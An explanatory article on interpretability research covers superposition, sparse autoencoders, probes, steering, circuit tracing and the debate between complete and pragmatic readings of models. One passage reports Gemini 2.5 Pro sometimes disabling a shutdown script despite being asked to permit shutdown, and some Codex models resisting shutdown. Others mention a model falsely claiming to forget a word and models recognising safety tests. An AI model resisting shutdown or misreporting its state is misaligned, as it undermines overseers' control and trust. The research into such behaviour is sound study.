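# Interpretability as evidence about what an AI model is doing, and how that evidence holds up as models grow

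## How researchers read the inside of a language model

Interpretability is the study of which properties of the input a trained neural network represents internally, and how it gets from them to an output. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Training produces numerical weights, often many billions of them, that nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program.

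Testing a model from the outside shows what it does on the tested inputs, but not why. A model may refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful or because one word in the prompt triggered the refusal, and the two replies can look identical. Interpretability researchers study the numbers the model computes between input and output. They disagree about how much their readings of these numbers reveal about the model and how much they are products of the tools used.

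### From text to activations

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out the arithmetic. To produce a reply, the software around the model uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

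Nearly all current models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers of the same general design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for one token at layer l is

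h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written.

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) acts on each token separately, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes. Through attention, the vector at the word "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. In the simplest version, the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Elhage and colleagues report that the residual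 stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network produces at one layer for one token. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, which makes measurement much easier than it is in a brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

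Part of that trouble is that the individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the coordinates would be completely different but the model would behave identically. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This gives each neuron its own role, so it at least makes sense to ask what a neuron stands for.

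### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model that they trained, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

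The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) worked out in detail. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". The hypothesis assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference. When one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference is rare if features are sparse, meaning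 that each is absent from most inputs. A neuron that overlaps with many of these directions would respond to many features, and so would look polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data can represent more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

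Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest reason. If two features each line up with one neuron and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a single on-off neuron has to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for one feature, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two, so training would favour the mixed neuron. Some recent work also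 finds the wide MLP layer fairly readable as it is.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, researchers need a way to find the hidden directions. They have mainly used the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the language model's activations. Training the SAE leaves the language model unchanged. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation by combining a few of them.

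The entries of this dictionary are called latents. A latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which assumes that they match. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note the practice of writing "latent" instead, because "feature" already has several meanings.

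The computation has three steps. Call the activation x.

1. The encoder compares x with a learned pattern for each latent. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The constant lets a latent stay off until the match is strong enough.
2. The result, z, is the sparse code. It has one number per latent, and nearly all of them should be zero.
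3. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by that latent's number in z and adds everything up: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The vector x̂ is the rebuilt activation.

Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in z, multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes that sum. Training the SAE would be pointless without this penalty, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild an activation in endlessly many ways by using many latents at once. Researchers usually also fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making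 z any sparser, by shrinking the numbers in z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the strength of latents. Suppose the correct description of an activation is a single latent at strength 2. If the SAE assigns it strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latent strengths.

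Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Each activation at that layer has 2,304 numbers. The dictionary had 32 times as many latents, 73,728, with a target of between 80 and 320 active at once. Each training run covered 500 million tokens.

The usual score for the result is explained variance:

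1 − (average of ||x − x̂||²) / (average of ||x − mean of x||²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than giving the average activation every time. Note what neither the loss nor this score contains. Meaning appears in neither of them, and neither does anything about what the model's later layers do with the activation. (Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can score well and still miss most of the features in data built from known ones.)

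A trained SAE produces numbered latents without names, so researchers have to label them afterwards. To label a latent, they run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what those passages share. If they are all contracts and court rulings, the label might be "legal language". Because there are so many latents, another language model usually does this step. Researchers can test a label by checking whether it predicts when the latent will be active on new text. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions a second way to interpret a latent, which is to intervene on the model along the latent's decoder direction and observe what changes. A label based only on the top passages describes when the latent is most active, but doesn't show what the weaker activations have in common or whether the model uses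 the direction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

An example small enough to do by hand shows both why the method can work and what it depends on. Let the activation have two coordinates and let the model have three features, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The SAE in this example uses exactly these three directions in both its encoder and decoder, with no added constants. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies the ReLU to each result.

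| Active features | Activation x | Dot products with A, B, C | Code z | Rebuilt x̂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B at strength 2 | (−1, √3) | −1, 2, −1 | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, √3) |
| A and B at strength 1 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/4, √3/4) |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

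When only one feature is active, the reconstruction is exact because the overlap between directions produces negative dot products, which the ReLU sets to zero. This holds even though each coordinate is polysemantic. The horizontal coordinate responds to all three features, and the vertical one responds to both B and C.

When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's dot product by a half, so both are recovered at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, which leaves the same activation as when none are active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart in this arrangement.

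How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active independently on 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens where any of them is active have two or more active. If each is active half the time, half of all tokens have at least two active, which is why features need to be sparse.

The example also shows that explained variance is only loosely related to whether the features are right. Suppose every token in a text has exactly two of the three features active, at strength 1, with all pairs equally common. Each activation then has length 1, its reconstruction has length 1/2, and the average activation is zero, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, even though every strength is wrong by half. Another dictionary scores a perfect 1 on this text. A plus B equals −C, and likewise for the other pairs, so three latents pointing along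 −A, −B and −C can reconstruct every activation with only one latent active. That dictionary also has a lower training loss, but each of its latents stands for a pair of features.

### Probes, steering, patching and ablation

Researchers can train an SAE without first choosing which properties to look for. When they already know which property interests them, they can use a probe, a small classifier (often logistic regression) trained on activations to detect that property. To build a probe for refusal, they record activations on prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, fit the classifier, and test it on held-out prompts. The quality of the labelled examples limits how good the probe can be.

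Probing leaves the model unchanged, but with the other standard techniques, researchers change something inside the model and observe the output. In steering, they add a chosen direction, scaled by some strength, to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE's decoder, or the difference between average activations on two sets of texts.

Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. For example, a researcher might record an activation while the model processes "The capital of France is", then run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and paste in the recorded numbers at the same layer and position. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the pasted numbers carried enough information about the country to cause the change.

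In ablation, researchers remove part of an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, to find out what depended on it.

### Four claims a reading might support

It is easy to slide from a result that one of these tools delivers to a conclusion that it doesn't. Four claims are worth keeping apart, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The information is present in the activations.
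2. The model uses it.
3. This is the mechanism behind the behaviour.
4. Nothing else relevant is going on.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. If a probe on a middle layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse, this shows only that information about refusal is present at that layer. The layer might hold a trace of something computed earlier that also causes the refusal by another path, and later layers might not use the trace at all.

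A failed probe shows even less. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two features share a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If each feature is active 1% of the time, a ReLU reading recovers about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear reading recovers 50%, however rare the features are, so a linear probe would do poorly even though the information is there.

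To show that a model uses a direction found in its activations, researchers have to intervene on that direction. If ablating (removing) it makes refusals stop, then refusals depended on it, at least on the prompts tested. Steering, which means adding a direction, is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. If steering produces a refusal, the direction can cause refusals, but it may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't use without the intervention. A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed part.

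Showing that a set of components is *the* mechanism for a behaviour takes still more evidence. An intervention that changes refusal doesn't show whether other components could produce refusal equally well, or whether the same components are at work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals). *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies this caution to attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. Even if a head matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and has a reversible ablation effect, a label for its role is not justified until matched interventions have tested that role. Shi and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches the computation the model actually performs, by whether it predicts how changes it was not fitted to affect both the model's internals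 and its behaviour.

Interpretability papers often word their results more strongly than their methods support. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each one. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, since a verb like "encodes" means different things to different researchers, and they don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

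Safety guarantees would need the fourth claim, which differs in kind from the others. Finding a mechanism for honest answers doesn't rule out a separate mechanism for deceptive ones that the test prompts never triggered. An SAE with an explained variance below 1 fails to reconstruct part of the activation, and even a perfect score would apply only to the layer and texts used to calculate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes enumerative safety as an "ambitious dream". It would require a complete list of a model's features, in terms people can understand, from which one could conclude that the model will not deceive. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can't support that conclusion, because they can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one.

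## The case that a model can be broken down into readable parts

The most ambitious position in interpretability is that researchers can break a trained network into parts, work out what each part does, and describe the network completely enough to show that it is not doing certain things. Much of the evidence for this position comes from a series of papers published between 2023 and 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

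### The argument

Language models can handle sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, which a table of memorized answers couldn't do. Sharkey and colleagues trace this kind of interpretability research to the hypothesis that networks generalize by learning pieces of computation and reusing them across many inputs. If that is right, there should be far fewer pieces than possible inputs, and someone who understood the pieces could predict what the network will do on untried inputs.

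Bricken and colleagues add that breaking a model into parts may be the only way to understand it. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they see no way to search or list it unless it splits into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

The next premise is that researchers can find these parts, although nothing in the training process marks them. Most holders of this view have looked for directions, because the obvious candidates, neurons and attention heads, tend to be polysemantic. They also prefer methods that don't require choosing the concepts in advance, because a model may use concepts that people wouldn't guess. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it would represent whether each square held a black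 or a white piece, but it represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Once a part is found, someone must also be able to describe it. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description of when the part is active and another of how it affects the rest of the network, and the two should agree.

Enumerative safety relies on the last premise, that a sufficiently complete inventory of accurately described parts would include any deceptive mechanism in the model, even if no test had ever triggered it. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will also be safe in deployment.

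### A one-layer model in 2023

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, nearly the simplest language model that has an MLP layer. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion of its activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

One of those latents is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent is inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic latent is active there. No neuron is equivalent to this latent, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

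An SAE's training does not depend on how the model later uses the activations, so the researchers could use the model's output as an independent check on the label. When they removed the latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, the model produced text that fitted the label. They also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, and an SAE on that model had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original latent.

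(Arabic script was a convenient choice, because a program can recognize it from the characters alone. Most latents are much harder to check this way.)

To find out how typical such latents are, one of the researchers scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A score above 8 meant roughly "quite interpretable", and 0 meant the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons.

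To test whether the SAE was only picking up patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a second SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the second SAE's latents were active on a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. So training had put structure into the original model's activations beyond what was already in the text.

They also measured how much of the layer's work the dictionary captured. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the MLP's contribution would have. They warn against reading this as 79% of the layer explained, because they expect a long tail of rare features, with each further gain needing more latents than the last. They also leave open whether the model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description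 after the fact.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

It wasn't clear whether a method that worked on a one-layer model would also work on a commercial assistant. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They found latents for people, places and abstract concepts such as sarcasm. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images of it, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text.

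In one example, researchers studied a latent that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. To check whether it detected only Python errors, they tried C and Scheme, and it was active there too. To check whether it detected typos in general, they put the same misspelling into an English sentence, where it was inactive. But it was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

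The evidence so far concerns when the latent is active. To test what it does, the researchers steered the model by clamping the latent, or holding it at a chosen value. When they clamped it to three times its highest observed value, the model responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without it, and in one variant of the prompt it rewrote the code with the bug fixed. In the best-known of these experiments, the researchers clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and the model started to describe itself as the bridge.

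Clamping a latent this far outside its normal range reveals little about what the model ordinarily relies on, and ablation is better evidence of that. Given a sentence that called for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude favoured "Sacramento". The five latents whose removal mattered most to that answer were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the original prompt, so anyone reading off the most active latents would probably have missed it. (They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.)

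The paper's most direct link to safety was a small case of untruthful behaviour. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and Claude claimed it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They found the latent without looking for one about inner conflict, which is the claimed advantage of methods that don't start from a list of concepts.

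Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but a model trained on human writing should be expected to represent such things, and representing lies is different from telling them. The researchers say their work doesn't show that any latent is useful for safety. They also thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains.

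### From a list of parts to a mechanism

A dictionary of latents identifies a model's parts, but to explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how those parts affect one another. This is difficult because an MLP sits between one layer's latents and the next, and its nonlinear function mixes them together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by replacing the MLPs.

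Their replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of latents, few of them active at once. Instead of rebuilding the activation it receives, however, it reads the residual stream at each layer and tries to produce what the MLPs would have written. A latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement model had the same top next token as the original in 50% of test cases. (They restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly, but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones.)

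That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They record the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. They then add back the transcoder's error at each layer as an unexplained "error node". These corrections guarantee that the new version matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

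With attention fixed and the MLPs gone, latents affect each other linearly. The influence of a source latent s on a target latent t is

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the input to t is the sum of all the influences on it. If these are 3, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 4, and it is easy to see where most of it came from. An attribution graph is the diagram of these influences, running from the tokens of the prompt through the latents to the output. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so the researchers prune those that matter little to the answer. By default this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar latents by hand.

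Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, plans its rhymes in advance, even though it outputs one token at a time. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added the concept "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green". Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, which fits the premise that networks reuse their parts.

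The arithmetic case is less surprising but can be checked more closely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, using a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, and when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. The first answer would fit the model using the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second, and the researchers advise treating such explanations with caution.

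Addition also showed that labels based on example texts alone can be wrong. The researchers could test every pair of two-digit numbers, so they could see exactly what each latent did, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts. For instance, they had mislabeled the "6 plus 9" latent as representing sums ending in 5. Nobody can test a latent for refusal as exhaustively.

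### What circuit tracing misses

Ameisen and colleagues list the method's failures in unusual detail. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. Asked in which of three years World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

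The error nodes are another gap. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents and a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. This failure matters because a safety team would especially want an explanation for disguised requests.

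The researchers also tested how faithful the graph is to the original model. A latent's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how much removing it from the original model would change other latents (a rank correlation of 0.72). When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. In the case studies, they tended to try an intervention over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect, which makes the test fairly lenient.

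In their companion study of Haiku, the researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes covered only a fraction of the computation. The published cases are therefore good evidence that readable mechanisms exist, but weak evidence of how much of a model consists of them. Outside researchers can now look for such mechanisms in open models, using the tools Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library that its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

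### The ambition after 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the aim of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would reveal everything going on inside a model. He set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His reason was that training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and nobody can catch it in the act without seeing inside the model. The 2027 goal is less ambitious than the scan, since a tool could detect most problems without revealing everything. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*.

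*On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, still defends the larger aim. It points out that biologists have made great progress on living systems with imperfect measurements, while researchers can record everything in a neural network and repeat any experiment as often as they like. It also gives a best guess of fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, so slow progress so far may be weak evidence about what is possible. These are reasons to keep trying more than evidence that the attempt will succeed, and the essay concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour anyone can ultimately explain.

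Researchers can look for a model's readable parts without SAEs. Goodfire also works on parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, argues that individual neurons are already readable enough. Ameisen and colleagues note that attribution graphs can also be built from neurons, though their own neuron-based graphs were worse. This dispute over neurons is about where to look for a model's parts. Similarly, if SAE latents turned out to be products of how SAEs are trained, that would undermine the claim that researchers have found a model's parts but leave open whether it has any.

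Doubts about labels, whether written by people or language models, concern the premise that someone can describe each part accurately. As models grow, it becomes harder both to find the parts and to describe them. The premise that the inventory of parts can be complete is the most vulnerable, because it requires all the other premises to hold for nearly everything in the model. People dispute this premise when they ask whether a reading that finds no problems can show that there are none. Those who favour partial readings tested on practical tasks mostly give up on completeness and keep the other premises, and audits of deployed models test how much an incomplete inventory can already reveal.

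## The case for partial readings tested on practical tasks

Some researchers no longer aim for a complete account of a model and ask what a partial one is useful for. The best-known statement of this position is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead work on specific problems in preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and measure its progress on tasks with checkable results.

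They concede that, in a strictly technical sense, this means giving up on the ambitious goal of near-complete understanding, which still seems far off to them and which they don't think safety requires. They read the field's record as showing that networks have some legible structure, which captures the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have done well on the legible part and made little progress on the tail. If that is right, someone can correctly explain why a model did a particular thing without being able to list everything else it does.

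### Working backwards from a problem

The method starts with a goal that matters for future systems, such as telling whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. Nobody can study future systems yet, so the researchers look for a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy would make them more confident of progress on the real problem. They then try the methods that take the least effort first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and develop new ones only if those fail.

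In one case the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, a series of maths problems in a command-line environment. The model learned partway through that it was going to be shut down before it could finish, and the environment contained a shutdown script that it could disable. Sometimes it did so, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looks like a model protecting itself. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was struggling to reconcile two instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without having examined a single activation. (Palisade, an AI safety research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with that instruction, so the explanation doesn't carry over to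 every model.)

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes this kind of work as building a case about one incident, which is much easier than proving that a model is aligned. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, and it chooses problems accordingly. Of the four claims a reading might support, the team wants evidence for those about what the model used and what drove a given behaviour. It doesn't try to show that nothing else is going on.

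Internal methods are still worth using where simpler ones fail. Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case in which Anthropic's researchers steered a model that had begun to recognize its safety tests as tests. Probes, another example, reuse numbers that the model computes anyway, so a company can run them on every conversation with little extra computation.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

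The DeepMind team's experience with SAEs contributed a lot to the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly judged progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Nanda and colleagues now regard that as a tactical error. Perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody knew how to tell what SAEs could do from an error that had shrunk without reaching zero.

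The team got a clearer answer from a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and published the results in March 2025. They had expected SAEs to help most when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. An ordinary linear probe can rely on any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer accidental patterns to rely on, so it should generalize better.

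Probes trained on SAE latents to detect harmful intent generalized worse than an ordinary probe trained on the model's original activations. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It too generalized worse, which suggests that the reconstructions lost some of the information about harmful intent. The team then cut back its basic research on SAEs, though it kept them as a tool.

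Harmful intent is only one concept, and SAEs might have been unlucky with it. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison that year in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle: very few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did win on some datasets. But any additional method will win somewhere by luck, so the researchers asked a stricter question. Suppose one person may choose between SAE probes and ordinary ones, using held-out data to decide, and another has only the ordinary ones. Does the first person end up with better classifiers? They found no consistent advantage. (Nanda was an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

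Nanda and colleagues cite one exception, a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though even in that study the SAE did worse when the data were all in English.

### The dispute over steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on steering as well as detection. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatically generated labels for the SAE's latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

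Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection tests included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

To measure steering, the researchers had the model answer ordinary instructions while each method pushed it toward the concept. A second language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

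3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any answer with a 0 among its three ratings scores 0. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore gets no credit if it ignores the question. The averages over the four layers were as follows.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
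| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

In the two SAE rows, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the latent, so in many cases the dictionary contained a usable latent but the existing label pointed to a different one. The classifier in the bottom row, which counts words and has no access to the model, did about as well, because texts written by a language model to express a concept tend to contain telltale words. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

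Steering is a better test of that, and the methods rank differently on it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that reveals a concept may be poor at producing it. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering either. Prompting beat every other method, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE steering stayed close to 0.165 on both.

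Wu and colleagues blamed part of the SAEs' poor performance on the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation by replacing the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share best predicted. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag matches. Then they steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, using a separately chosen strength for each.

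On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, which had scored roughly 0.6 on this model in the original benchmark. That score is far above the SAE scores in AxBench and above those of the two simple methods based on labelled activations, but still below prompting.

Some of the improvement comes from an easier test. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches they could find, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from existing labels. The new result therefore shows that a dictionary contains latents that steer well, but not how common they are. Jørgensen and Hansen also took LoRA's score from the earlier paper, which tested it on different concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts too, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels. But SAE steering closed most of its gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept, and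 Jørgensen and Hansen argue that simpler labels can't explain all of that.

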